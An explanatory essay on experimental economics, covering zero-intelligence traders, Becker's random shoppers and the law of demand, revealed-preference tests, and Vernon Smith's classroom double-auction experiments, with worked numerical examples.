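# Zero-intelligence traders: when market rules, not rational agents, produce the predicted outcome

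## The question: who or what produces the predicted outcome?

A zero-intelligence trader is a computer program that trades in a market by naming prices at random. Economists began using these programs in the early 1990s to separate the effects of traders' reasoning from the effects of market rules, which are always mixed in ordinary markets. If a market of random programs ends up close to the outcome that economic theory predicts for careful, self-interested people, careful reasoning cannot have produced that result. The same problem arises whenever someone attributes a good outcome to the intelligence of the participants.

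Economists usually assume that people optimise, meaning that each person picks the best available action given what they want, know and can afford. From this assumption they derive a prediction, such as the price at which a good will trade. When the price in an actual market is close to the prediction, it is natural to conclude that the traders were optimising.

A market can reach the predicted outcome without its traders being optimisers. The derivation shows that optimising traders would produce the outcome, but it leaves open whether other kinds of traders would too. Vernon Smith, who won a Nobel prize for his laboratory experiments in economics, wrote in *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2002) that economists confuse necessary with sufficient conditions, although "A implies B" never allows one to infer that B implies A. His explanation was that logic takes effort,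 and that theorists who seldom slip while proving theorems make less of that effort at other times. Shyam Sunder, who studied random bidders with Gode, argued in *Determinants of economic interaction* (2006) that individual optimisation may be enough to bring certain markets near the predicted outcome without being necessary for it.

Sunder also described the opposite argument, which has the same flaw. Psychologists have found that people who act on intuition are poor at optimising, especially at unfamiliar tasks. Critics infer that the economic theory is wrong, because economists derived it by assuming optimisation. But if people can reach the predicted outcome without optimising, evidence that they optimise badly counts against the theory as a description of how individuals decide, not against its prediction of the outcome.

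One problem is that the theory identifies where an economy comes to rest but doesn't describe how trading gets it there (Sunder, 2023, *The importance of structural rationality*). Textbooks fill the gap with a story that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. An auctioneer calls out prices, everyone reports how much they would buy or sell, and nobody trades until the amounts match. Few markets work like this, and Sunder adds that people in such an auction would have reason to misreport what they want. Edward Chamberlin, who ran the first classroom markets at Harvard in the 1940s, wondered whether economists had come to "share their unique knowledge of the equilibrium point with their theoretical creatures" (quoted in Bergstrom, 2002, *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science*).

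### A market with eight traders

A market with four buyers and four sellers can show what economists predict and how a market can fall short of that prediction. Each buyer wants one unit of a good. The buyers' *values*, the most each would pay, are 10, 8, 6 and 4. Each seller can supply one unit. The sellers' *costs*, the least each would accept, are 3, 5, 7 and 9. *Demand* is the number of units buyers want at a given price, and *supply* is the number sellers offer at that price.

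| Price | Units buyers want | Units sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| 4.50 | 3 | 1 |
| 5.50 | 3 | 2 |
| 6.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.50 | 2 | 3 |
| 8.50 | 1 | 3 |

The two amounts are equal at any price between 6 and 7. That price range, together with a quantity of two units, is the *competitive equilibrium*. At lower prices, some buyers go without and have reason to offer more, while higher prices leave some sellers with unsold goods and a reason to ask less.

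Suppose the buyer at 10 buys from the seller at 3, and the buyer at 8 from the seller at 5, both at a price of 6.50. The buyers gain 3.50 and 1.50, and so do the sellers, for a total of 10. The price doesn't affect the total, because whatever a buyer pays, a seller receives. So the *surplus* from trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, summed over all trades: (10 − 3) + (8 − 5) = 10.

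No other set of trades does better. A single trade yields at most 7. A third trade brings in the buyer at 6 and the seller at 7, which lowers the total by 1, and a fourth brings in the buyer at 4 and the seller at 9, which lowers it by another 5. Economists call these four people *extramarginal traders* because they would not trade at the competitive equilibrium. *Allocative efficiency* is the surplus that a market realises as a share of the largest surplus possible, here 10. It does not depend on how the traders divide the surplus.

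Sunder lists three ways a market can lose surplus. Traders may trade at a loss. If the buyer at 4 buys a unit from the seller at 9, total surplus falls by 5, whatever price they agree on. Traders may also miss profitable trades. If only the buyer at 10 and the seller at 3 trade, efficiency is 70%. The third way is displacement, where an extramarginal trader replaces someone who would trade at equilibrium.

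Displacement can occur even when everyone who trades makes a profit. Suppose the buyer at 6 bids 5.80 early on and the seller at 5 accepts, while the buyer at 10 buys from the seller at 3. If trading stops there, surplus is (10 − 3) + (6 − 5) = 8, or 80% of the maximum. The loss of 2 is the difference between the value of the buyer who missed out, 8, and the value of the buyer who got the unit, 6. The buyer at 8 could still buy from the seller at 7, which would raise the surplus to 9. Resale from the buyer at 6 to the buyer at 8 would instead restore the full 10, but experimenters normally forbid it.

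The result can be worse even if nobody loses money. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, 8 with 7, 6 with 5, and 4 with 3, all eight people trade, each pair has 1 to share, and the surplus is 4, or 40% of the maximum. The waste comes from producing too much. Compared with the equilibrium, the sellers at 7 and 9 spend 16 on two additional units, which in effect go to buyers who value them at a total of 10. Bergstrom reports that students also traded too much in Chamberlin's classroom markets, where they walked about the room and bargained in pairs. They made more trades than the equilibrium number in 39 of Chamberlin's 46 sessions and never made fewer.

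Prices also don't reliably indicate efficiency. If the four badly matched pairs each split the difference, they trade at 9.50, 7.50, 5.50 and 3.50. The average is 6.50, the middle of the equilibrium range, yet the market has lost 60% of its potential surplus. Conversely, the two best pairs could trade at 9 and 5.50, and the market would still be perfectly efficient.

This arithmetic does not involve anyone's reasoning. A clerk with a list of the eight numbers could tell people which two trades to make, and eight careless people could make the same trades by luck.

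### Environment, institution and behaviour

In *Economics in the Laboratory*, an essay first published in 1994, Smith (2007) divides every laboratory experiment into an environment, an institution and observed behaviour. This division makes it easier to tell what produces the outcome. The *environment* is what the participants bring or face, such as their values, costs and endowments. In the small market, it is the eight numbers. The *institution* is the set of rules for which messages people may send and how those messages become binding trades. *Behaviour* is the messages people choose to send, given the environment and the institution.

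Chamberlin's bargaining in pairs is one institution. Another is the *continuous double auction*, which Vernon Smith used in his classroom. Buyers and sellers may post or accept prices at any time, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. The same eight people with the same eight numbers could do differently under the two sets of rules. In Chamberlin's room, the buyer at 10 may meet the seller at 9 and settle without hearing that someone else would take 4. In the double auction, everyone can see the offers, so the seller at 9 has to compete with the seller who would take 4. A good outcome therefore isn't enough to show that the traders were clever, because the institution may have contributed to it.

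It is not always easy to separate market rules from traders' behaviour. If the buyer at 6 never bids above 6, for example, economists disagree about whether that is a rule of the market or something the buyer does. Sunder regards a ban on losing trades as so weak that it hardly differs from the budget limits that markets impose on everybody. Gjerstad and Shachat disagree in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. They argue that an exchange can sensibly refuse a bid that exceeds the cash a buyer has brought, but cannot stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because it has no way to observe that value. They therefore count staying within one's value as individual rationality and credit its results to the trader.

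Under Smith's definitions, Gjerstad and Shachat have the stronger argument for ordinary markets, because choosing a bid is choosing a message. In a laboratory, however, the experimenter knows the traders' values and can make the limit one of the rules by writing software that rejects any bid that would lose money.

### How an experimenter can know the right answer

Outside a laboratory, nobody has the list of eight numbers, because values and costs are private. An observer who sees a price of 6.50 cannot tell whether it is the equilibrium price or how much surplus the traders failed to gain. Experimenters solve this by assigning values and costs to the traders. A buyer receives a card marked 8, and the experimenter promises to pay 8 for one unit of an otherwise worthless good, so buying at 6.50 earns the buyer 1.50. A seller with a card marked 5 pays 5 for each unit sold and keeps the rest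 of the price.

Economists call these *induced values*. The method rests on a modest assumption, which Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, states as the first of his precepts: offered a costless choice between more money and less, a person takes more. How much the person enjoys money does not matter. Let the experimenter pay a buyer R(q) in total for q units, with each further unit adding less than the one before, and let the market price be p. The buyer's satisfaction is U[R(q) − pq], where U is some unknown function that rises with money. It is greatest where

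[R′(q) − p] · U′ = 0.

Because U′ is positive, this can hold only if R′(q) = p. The buyer should therefore keep buying until the payment for one more unit falls to the price. This condition doesn't depend on the unknown function U, so the experimenter can read the buyer's demand off the payment schedule. Adding up all the buyers' schedules gives market demand, and the sellers' costs give supply in the same way. The experimenter therefore knows the equilibrium and the maximum surplus before anyone makes a bid, while each participant knows only what is on their own card.

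This derivation uses optimisation only to calculate the benchmark. The people holding the cards may or may not behave as the calculation assumes, and the experiment can show which.

Smith answered the objection that paying people in money is artificial by pointing out that a share certificate also has value only because of what its holder may claim with it. He was more worried that participants might care about things other than the payment. Trading takes effort, some people enjoy the game, and some mind how much others earn. Any of these would make a buyer's real value differ from the number on the card. Experimenters therefore often add a small commission for each trade, to compensate for the effort, and keep payments private so that people cannot compare them. Smith held that findings should carry over to markets outside the laboratory wherever conditions are similar, and that only field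 evidence can show how far they do.

### Three questions to put to any case

"The market reached equilibrium" might mean that the average price was right, that every price was right, that the right number of units changed hands, or that the traders realised nearly all the surplus. The badly matched pairs above meet only the first of these conditions. Traders may need very little skill to meet one condition and a good deal to meet another, so a claim about what produced the predicted outcome is of little use unless it specifies which outcome was predicted.

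The next question is *what happens when simpler agents replace the original ones under the same rules*. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes a method in which researchers model the market mechanism accurately, fill it with traders who have no strategy, and see how much the mechanism achieves by itself. Whatever human traders achieve beyond that measures what their behaviour adds. Scientists in many fields use a deliberately mindless *null model* like this. If the outcome still occurs, the missing ability was not necessary in that environment and under those rules. People may still have been using it, since good reasoners and random programs can produce the same outcome in different ways. If the outcome disappears, either the ability or something else removed with it helped produce it.

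Changing the rules or the environment can also change the outcome, even with the same agents. Rules are the more obvious candidate, but the environment can matter as much. *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (Gode and Sunder, 1997) drew attention to extramarginal traders, whose values and costs economists often ignore because these people are not supposed to trade. Suppose the buyer at 6 had a value of 5.20 instead. Displacing the buyer at 8 would then waste 2.80 instead of 2, but it would happen less readily, because the lower-value buyer could win without a loss only if the other buyer bid below 5.20. If the value were 6.90, displacement would happen more readily but waste only 1.10. Efficiency can therefore rise or fall without any change in the traders' intelligence.

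A changing market can also reveal trader behavior that a steady one would hide. Smith ran two double auctions in which demand rose from one trading period to the next. After each period he collected the buyers' cards and dealt out higher ones, so nobody could tell that overall demand had risen. The economist Kenneth Arrow had predicted that the price in such a market would always lag below equilibrium, the level that balances supply and demand. This mostly held for the first three periods, when only one of fifteen trades in the first experiment and three of fifteen in the second took place above equilibrium. But by the fifth period of the first experiment, all but one of the trades were above it, and by the sixth period of the second, ten of thirteen were at or above it. Smith explained that the traders had watched prices rise and had come to expect further increases, so sellers asked for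 more and buyers paid it. If he was right, traders with no memory should not produce this overshoot.

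## Becker's random shoppers and the downward-sloping demand curve

In the market with eight traders, demand fell as the price rose because no buyer would pay more than the good was worth to them. Economists usually explain falling demand this way, by saying that people compare what they want with what it costs. Gary Becker argued in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that even people who buy at random, or who buy whatever they bought last time, will tend to buy less of a good when its price goes up, because they have only so much money to spend.

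Economists call this tendency the *law of demand*. It is a much weaker prediction than competitive equilibrium because it covers only whether purchases rise or fall when a price changes. It does not address how the price came about or whether people end up with the goods they value most.

### Shoppers who choose at random

Suppose a shopper has an income M to spend on tea at price p and bread at price q. The combinations of x packets of tea and y loaves that use up the whole income form the *budget line*, px + qy = M. Becker's impulsive shopper picks a point on this line at random, with every point equally likely. If income is 120 and both prices are 2, the shopper buys anything from 0 to 60 packets of tea, and 30 on average.

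Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, derives the general result in a few lines. Let α be the share of income that the shopper happens to spend on tea. Then

x = αM/p and y = (1 − α)M/q.

Averaging over many shoppers, or over many trips by one shopper, replaces α with its mean. When every point on the line is equally likely, the mean share is one half, so average purchases of tea are M/(2p). If the price of tea doubles, average purchases halve.

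Part of that fall might occur only because the higher price of tea makes the shopper poorer. To remove this effect, economists imagine raising the shopper's income until it covers the old average purchases again. Thirty packets of tea at 4 and thirty loaves at 2 cost 180. With an income of 180, the shopper still buys less tea on average than before.

| Situation | Income | Price of tea | Average tea | Average bread |
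|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 120 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Tea doubles in price | 120 | 4 | 15 | 30 |
| Income raised to compensate | 180 | 4 | 22.5 | 45 |

Becker's proof was geometric and relied on every point on the budget line being equally likely. Peck shows that the distribution doesn't matter, provided the mean share of income spent on the good lies strictly between 0 and 1. Shoppers who spend an average of a fifth of their income on tea would buy an average of 12 packets at the old price and 6 at the new one.

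The derivation assumes that the mean share stays the same when the price changes. If shoppers were drawn to expensive tea, and the average share of the budget they spent on it rose from one fifth to three fifths as the price rose from 2 to 4, they would buy 18 packets instead of 12. Nobody would overspend, yet demand would rise with the price. So the budget produces the law of demand only in combination with a way of choosing that ignores prices, or at least isn't drawn to high ones.

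### Shoppers who keep to their habits

Becker's other irrational shoppers are inert. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) describes them as buying what they bought before unless a price change means they can no longer afford it. If the price of tea rises, those who bought little can carry on, while those who bought a lot have to change what they buy.

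With the same numbers, suppose the inert shoppers start spread evenly along the old budget line, so they buy 30 packets on average. The price of tea then doubles and everyone's income rises to 180. A shopper who used to buy x packets and 60 − x loaves now needs 4x + 2(60 − x) = 120 + 2x to buy the same again. That is affordable only if x is 30 or less, so half the shoppers can keep buying what they bought before.

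Suppose the others give up bread before tea. Those who bought up to 45 packets can still do so, but an income of 180 buys no more than 45, so anyone who bought more has to cut back to 45. Average purchases fall from 30 to about 28. Even if every shopper who had to change spent the entire income on tea, the average would only stay at 30.

This version depends on people having different habits. If every shopper had started with 30 packets and 30 loaves, they could all still afford that combination after the compensated price rise, and demand for tea would not fall.

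In both versions, the limit on spending largely explains why demand falls as the price rises. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, calls such limits facts about the social organisation of capitalism rather than about how individuals act. Treating a spending limit as a market rule is less contentious than treating the ban on losing trades as one, since even Gjerstad and Shachat accept that a market can enforce a cash limit.

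### The rational shopper with the same demand

Now consider a shopper who maximises satisfaction from tea and bread, given by √(xy). This is the same as maximising xy. Since y = (M − px)/q on the budget line, the shopper maximises x(M − px)/q, which peaks where M − 2px = 0. The best choice is therefore x = M/(2p), and the shopper always spends half of income on each good. Economists call such tastes *Cobb-Douglas preferences*.

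This is the random shoppers' average at every price and every income. Someone who sees only average purchases cannot tell whether the shoppers were optimising or picking at random, however many price changes they observe.

In a standard defence of economic theory, Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic if its predictions are good, so economists could treat people "as if" they optimised. *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (Murray, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Becker concluded that economists could just as well describe households as behaving "as if" they were irrational, and that the main evidence for the usual description supports this one equally well.

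Becker meant to protect the economics of markets from criticism of its psychology, but Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer use his result against part of that economics. They argue that if an assumption should be kept only if it improves predictions, and random shoppers yield the same demand curve as rational ones, then economists should drop the assumption of rationality. Economists would also have to drop the claim that markets make the best use of resources, because it rests on people choosing what benefits them most. *Of Microfoundations* likewise calls it strange to insist on keeping a superfluous assumption.

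Their point about welfare is sound. Suppose the random shoppers in the example also have the tastes √(xy), but ignore them when shopping. With an income of 120 and both prices at 2, the optimiser reaches a satisfaction of √(30 × 30) = 30. The random shoppers, some of whom buy almost nothing but tea, average about 23.6, which the optimiser could reach with an income of about 94. The random shoppers therefore waste the equivalent of about a fifth of their money, but average demand doesn't reveal this because it is the same in both cases.

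The case for dropping rationality altogether is weaker, because it rests only on the slope of demand. Economists make other predictions, which differ for rational and random shoppers.

### What more detailed data can show

When the price of tea doubles and income stays at 120, a random shopper's purchase changes from a draw between 0 and 60 to an independent draw between 0 and 30. One shopper in four therefore buys more tea after the price rise, or three in eight if income is raised to compensate. These violations of the law of demand disappear in the averages. For a hundred shoppers, average purchases would typically fall within about 2 packets of 30 before the rise and within 1 packet of 15 after it.

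Conversely, total demand may break the theory's rules even when every individual obeys them, as Kagel and Battalio (1980) point out in *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*. They therefore tested individuals, and used animals because such experiments are cheap and easy to control. In one experiment, four pigeons worked for access to food. The researchers gave each bird half its usual food free and halved the food earned per response, so that the old combination of work and food was still possible. All four birds then worked less, as the theory of optimising choice requires. Their choices were also very steady, with standard errors of only 1–2% of average income, whereas birds that picked one random point a day would have varied far more.

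The random model also makes testable predictions about averages. The mean share of income spent on tea stays the same whatever happens to prices or income. The formula for bread doesn't include the price of tea, so a rise in that price should leave average purchases of bread unchanged. In *Demand curves for animal consumers*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues found that animals' demand curves slope downwards, with and without compensation for lost income. But for essential goods, a rise in the price of one also reduced consumption of the other. Neither Becker's random shoppers nor an optimiser with Cobb-Douglas preferences would behave this way, so the result counts against both of the shoppers in the example, though not against optimisation with other preferences.

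Rats sometimes violated an even more basic assumption of the example, that both kinds of shopper spend all their money. When Kagel and Battalio's group sharply changed the relative prices of food and water, hungry and thirsty rats consistently left part of their allowance unspent and lost weight.

### Random choice as a baseline for tests of rationality

Economists can test whether someone's purchases are consistent without knowing what the person likes. If a shopper buys bundle A when bundle B is cheaper, and later buys B when A is cheaper, no stable ranking of the two can explain both choices. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, extends this idea to longer chains of choices. A person who never violates it behaves as if maximising a utility function.

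Passing such a test means little if almost anyone would pass. In the compensated example, a random shopper contradicts an earlier choice only by buying fewer than 30 packets at the old price and more than 30 at the new price. The probabilities of these purchases are one half and one third, so only one random shopper in six would fail.

Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that economists use Becker's random shopper to measure how demanding a test of rationality is. The more often random choices fail the test, the more informative it is when a person passes. Hammond and Traub (2012), in *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference*, give an example with two budgets of $100. Once a person has chosen in a certain range on the first budget line, a random choice on the second passes with probability 5/9. Many researchers also tolerate small inconsistencies. If they allow those that waste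 up to 10% of the budget, the probability rises to 7/9, which makes people look more rational and the test less informative.

Hammond and Traub designed a stricter test for 41 non-economics students at the University of Warwick. The students divided a budget between two assets, each paying out in only one of two possible outcomes. Over 16 rounds, the computer adapted later budget lines to a student's earlier choices. The third line in a round ran through the student's first two choices, and a consistent student had to pick a point between them. In one illustration, the first two choices are (22, 67) and (61, 24), and a random choice on the third line would land between them about 47% of the time.

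Only 49% of the students' choices satisfied GARP exactly. In earlier experiments, the proportion of people who satisfied it ranged from below 10% to almost 100%, depending on the design. Such figures have to be compared with how often random choosers would satisfy GARP on the same budgets. Hammond and Traub made this comparison for each student, with random choice as the hypothesis to be rejected, whereas Bronars had started from rationality and used random choice as the alternative. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, also start from random behaviour and require evidence that a consumer is at least approximately maximising.

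The random shopper has become a null model for individual choice, although Becker introduced it to explain the behaviour of averages. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, trace this change and survey six experiments that use random choice as the alternative to rational choice. Their 2009 working paper, *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, cites consumer experiments by Reinhard Sippel, James Cox and Aurelio Mattei, and James Andreoni and John Miller's test of whether people are consistent in their generosity. Moscati and Tubaro judge the "as if" defence weak and think it has harmed the design of experiments on rational choice.

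These experiments can reject random choice, which shows that purchases have some order, but not that optimisation produced it. A shopper who follows the rule "spend half on tea and half on bread" will pass every test of consistency and easily beat the random benchmark without comparing any two bundles.

### Choice that is only partly random

Real choices may be neither fully random nor fully determined. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2018), in *Law of Demand and Stochastic Choice*, prove a law of demand for shoppers whose choices vary by chance but meet a consistency condition. For any option a in a small menu A, which is itself part of a larger menu B,

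p(a, B) = p(a, A) · p(A, B).

Here p(a, B) is the probability of choosing a from B, and p(A, B) is the probability that a choice from B falls in A. The condition means that adding other options never changes the relative odds of two options the shopper might choose.

The proof also assumes that shoppers always spend their whole income. Under these assumptions, if each good's price change is multiplied by the change in its average purchases after a compensated price change, the sum over all goods cannot be positive. In the tea example, the sum is 2 × (−7.5) + 0 × 15 = −15. Without compensation, average purchases of a good still fall when its price rises if it is a *normal good*, one that people do not buy less of as they get richer.

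Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues present Becker's random choice as one case of their theory, but it fits only loosely. Suppose the bundles are (20, 40) and (40, 10), with tea listed first. At the old prices, Becker's shopper might choose (20, 40) but never (40, 10), which would leave money unspent. After the compensated price rise, the reverse is true. Both bundles are affordable each time, yet their relative odds change, which the condition forbids. The researchers prove that under their condition, shoppers choose only from the top bundles in a consistent ranking, and chance only decides among those. Their theorem therefore covers shoppers who are undecided between equally good options. Becker's shoppers have no ranking at all, and they obey the law of demand for the arithmetical reason that Peck gives.

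### Who changes the prices?

Israel Kirzner, an Austrian-school economist, replied to Becker in the same journal in August 1962. According to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, he accepted that random and inert shoppers might respond to a change in price, but objected that Becker had not explained where prices come from or why they move towards equilibrium. Kirzner thought this process requires people who act with purpose, find that their plans have failed and make better ones.

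Suppose a hundred random shoppers, each with an income of 120, come to a shop that has 1,500 packets of tea at a price of 2. They try to buy about 3,000 packets, and many go without. A price of 4 would bring demand down to 1,500, but Becker's shoppers do nothing to raise the price. Those who miss out choose at random again next time. A shopper who wanted tea might offer more, or a shopkeeper might notice the empty shelves and charge more, but either would be acting for a reason. Langlois (2009) objects in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* that the shoppers take prices as given, and that the firms that set them presumably respond rationally.

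Becker did have an account of supply. As *Of Microfoundations* explains, higher prices make more methods of production profitable, and firms cannot make losses forever, so more firms survive when prices are high. Armen Alchian had argued in 1950 that markets select firms that make a profit, whether by skill or by luck. This may explain why supply rises with price without assuming that any firm maximises its profit. But it also takes the price as given, so it doesn't answer Kirzner's objection.

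Kirzner also had a more philosophical objection. In their introduction to a 2009 edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960), Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet summarise it as the claim that Becker's individuals are rational after all, because he implicitly assumes that they pursue objectives. This objection is less convincing, because the average purchase is M/(2p) even if shoppers buy at random and pursue no objective.

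Becker published a reply in February 1963, and Kirzner published a rejoinder. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer report that Becker's reply doesn't address prices, and they suspect that he tacitly relied on Walras's auctioneer to set them. They answer Kirzner by arguing that a market's rules can generate prices without such a planner, as in the double auction, and they cite Gode and Sunder's random bidders in support.

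## Vernon Smith's classroom auctions

Kirzner objected that Becker had not explained how prices move towards equilibrium. In the classroom markets run by Edward Chamberlin and Vernon Smith, the students set the prices themselves. Chamberlin's students regularly missed the predicted outcome, while most of Smith's came close to it.

### Haggling in Chamberlin's classroom

Chamberlin published his results in 1948. His students held cards with values or costs and bargained in pairs until they struck a deal or time ran out. He ran each market only once and wrote the price of each deal on the blackboard, but students heard few of the offers that others made or refused.

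Bergstrom (2004), in *Experimental Markets and Chamberlin's Excess Trading Conjecture*, reports that the students made too many trades in 42 of the 46 sessions and that average prices were consistently lower than predicted. Berczi (1979), in *Chamberlin's Experimental Markets Revisited*, writes that Chamberlin could explain the high number of trades but not the low prices.

Bergstrom proves that if students keep trading until no remaining buyer and seller could both gain, they cannot make fewer trades than at equilibrium. If they did, at least one buyer and one seller who would trade at equilibrium would be left without a trade. The buyer's value would exceed the seller's cost, so the two could still make a deal. Chamberlin made sure no such deals remained. In four or five sessions he found one that a buyer and seller had missed, and he recorded it as if they had agreed on a price halfway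 between their cards. This explains why he never saw too few trades. Bergstrom and Eugene Kwok later studied 31 classrooms, and a few of those groups made too few trades.

An example from the same paper shows that traders can realise most of the surplus with little skill. Sixteen sellers have costs of 10 and eight have costs of 30, while sixteen buyers have values of 20 and eight have values of 40. At equilibrium, they make 16 trades at a price of 20, for a surplus of 320. If they instead pair up at random and trade whenever both can gain, the most likely result is 19 trades with a surplus of 290, an efficiency of 91%.

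### What Smith changed

*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) describes ten experiments from a series that Smith began in 1955. He kept the private cards but made two main changes. Students now raised a hand and called out their bids and asks to the whole room, and anyone on the other side could accept. They also traded in the same market several times. Smith closed each trading period after five to ten minutes, then opened another in which everyone kept the same card.

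Repetition let students use what they learned in one period when they bargained in the next. Smith wrote that he could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium only through some learning of this kind.

He also made the no-loss constraint a rule by telling the students never to trade at a loss. Most students could trade only one unit per period, and nobody could buy to resell, as traders do in asset markets. Smith didn't pay the students in these experiments, but he thought they were highly motivated.

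### Test 1

In Smith's first test, 11 buyers had values from $3.25 down to $0.75, in steps of 25 cents. The 11 sellers' costs covered the same range. At a price of $2.00, six buyers were willing to buy and six sellers were willing to sell, so economic theory predicted six trades at $2.00. The largest possible surplus was 2.50 + 2.00 + 1.50 + 1.00 + 0.50 + 0 = $7.50. The last term is zero because the sixth buyer's value and the sixth seller's cost were both $2.00.

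The rules allowed much worse outcomes. As Smith pointed out, the buyer at $3.25 could have bought from the seller at $3.25, the buyer at $3.00 from the seller at $3.00, and so on. Everyone would have traded and nobody would have lost money, but the surplus would have been zero.

To measure how close prices came to the prediction, Smith defined a *coefficient of convergence*,

α = 100 · σ₀ / P₀, where σ₀ = √[Σ(pᵢ − P₀)² / n].

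Here P₀ is the predicted price, the pᵢ are the trade prices, and n is the number of trades. An ordinary standard deviation measures how far prices are from their average, but Smith measured how far they were from P₀, so α is low only when prices are both steady and close to the prediction.

| Period | Trades (6 predicted) | Average price ($2.00 predicted) | Typical distance from $2.00 (σ₀) | α (%) |
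|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 24 cents | 11.8 |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 16 cents | 8.1 |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 10 cents | 5.2 |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 11 cents | 5.5 |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 7 cents | 3.5 |

The typical distance from the predicted price fell from about 24 cents in the first period to 7 cents in the fifth. Most of the distance in the first period arose because the average price was 20 cents below the prediction. Prices in that period varied around their average by about 13 cents.

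Smith did not report efficiency for this test, but his records of who traded are enough to calculate it for the last two periods. In the fifth, the students made six trades and no extramarginal trader took part, so they realised the whole $7.50. In the fourth, one extramarginal buyer and one extramarginal seller also traded. All prices in the test were between $1.70 and $2.25, so under the no-loss rule they must have been the buyer at $1.75 and the seller at $2.25. Including them wasted 50 cents, so efficiency was 93%.

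Prices converged at different speeds in different groups, even with the same cards and rules. In tests 9 and 10, Smith gave two groups identical values and costs and let each person trade two units. By the third period, α was 13.2 in one group and 2.2 in the other, a difference due to either the people or chance. Prices converged fastest in test 5, with a graduate class in economic theory, where α was below 1 by the third period. But that test also used different values and costs, so it does not show that the students' training helped.

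### When prices missed the prediction

In test 4, every seller had the same cost, $3.10, which was also the predicted price. Trades averaged $3.53 in the first period and $3.32 in both the third and the fourth. Smith then handed out new buyers' cards to reduce demand, but the average stayed between $3.25 and $3.30 for three more periods. Prices had become fairly steady about 20 cents above the prediction.

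The sellers would have earned nothing at the predicted price, and none had a lower cost that made it worth undercutting the others. Smith later repeated the design with cash payments and a five-cent commission on each trade. The market reached equilibrium by the second period, and every trade in the third was at $3.10. The sellers' resistance therefore came from a lack of reward, but Smith introduced the payments and the commission together, so it is unclear whether the payments alone would have been enough.

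In Test 8, Smith changed the rule for quoting prices so that only sellers could name them, as in most shops, and buyers could only accept or refuse. The predicted price was $2.25. In the first period, five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80. The remaining sellers then undercut one another, and the last three buyers paid $2.35, $2.00 and $2.00. The buyers who had overpaid refused high offers from then on, and by the third and fourth periods the average price was down to $2.12. Smith concluded that letting only sellers quote prices may favour buyers.

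When he allowed buyers to bid as well, the average moved to $2.23 and then $2.29. Individual prices were still about as far from the prediction (α was 7.8 and 6.1 in these two periods, compared with 7.0 just before the change), but they now fell on both sides of it. One group of students is too little evidence for a general claim about quoting rules. The test does show that traders' memories can affect prices, because the buyers' refusals were a response to what had happened in the first period.

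### How prices adjust

Economists' standard account of how prices move towards equilibrium, named after Walras, was that prices change faster when the gap between the amounts people want to buy and sell is larger. Test 4 did not fit this account well. Many sellers were left without buyers at prices just above $3.10, so by this account the price should have fallen quickly.

Smith proposed that how fast prices move toward equilibrium depends on *excess rent*. "Rent" is an older word for a trader's gain. Excess rent at a given price is the total that everyone willing to trade at that price would gain if they all could, minus the total gain at equilibrium. Some of the gains in the first total are hypothetical, because there are not enough trading partners for everyone.

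The two accounts give different predictions for test 1:

| Price | Units buyers want | Units sellers offer | Excess supply | Total gain if all could trade | Excess rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 6 | 6 | 0 | $7.50 | $0 |
| $2.50 | 4 | 8 | 4 | $8.50 | $1.00 |
| $3.00 | 2 | 10 | 8 | $11.50 | $4.00 |

The price should fall twice as fast from $3.00 as from $2.50 if its speed is proportional to excess supply, and four times as fast if its speed is proportional to excess rent.

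Smith's explanation began with how individuals bargain. Traders compare the latest price with the number on their own card and resist more strongly when they have little to gain. Sellers give way once they realise they may not get the gain they hoped for. The results of test 6 fit this idea. No seller had a cost above $4.00 and the predicted price was $10.75, so all of them stood to gain a great deal. They gave in easily at first, and prices averaged only $5.29, but by the fourth period the average had risen to $10.90.

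The total gain on paper is also lowest at the equilibrium price. If D(p) and S(p) are the amounts demanded and supplied at price p, the total at price P is

R(P) = ∫ D(p) dp (from P upwards) + ∫ S(p) dp (from 0 to P).

The slope of total rent as a function of price is S(P) − D(P), which is zero where supply equals demand. Vernon Smith thought this made Adam Smith's "Invisible Hand" easier to see, because one could interpret a competitive market as seeking to minimise total rent. But the minimum follows from the supply and demand curves alone, so it exists whether or not a market reaches it, and none of the students had the information to calculate it.

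To compare the excess-rent and excess-supply accounts, Smith estimated the price change each would wrongly predict at the equilibrium price, where there should be none. Excess rent did better overall, though it did slightly worse in test 1, with an error of 2.8 cents per trade against 2.6 for excess supply.

*The Nature of Excess* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Price, 2010) explains a weakness in this comparison. In nearly all such experiments, excess supply and excess rent rise together as the price moves away from equilibrium, so nobody can tell which one drives prices without assuming an exact mathematical form for the relationship. In 1965, Smith avoided this problem by giving all buyers the same value and all sellers the same cost. With 11 buyers and 13 sellers, for instance, two sellers are left over at every price between the cost and the value, but excess rent still grows with the price. His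 results favoured excess rent, but when Al-Ubaydli and colleagues reanalysed the data separately for each level of excess supply, excess rent had a significant effect in only one of their six tests.

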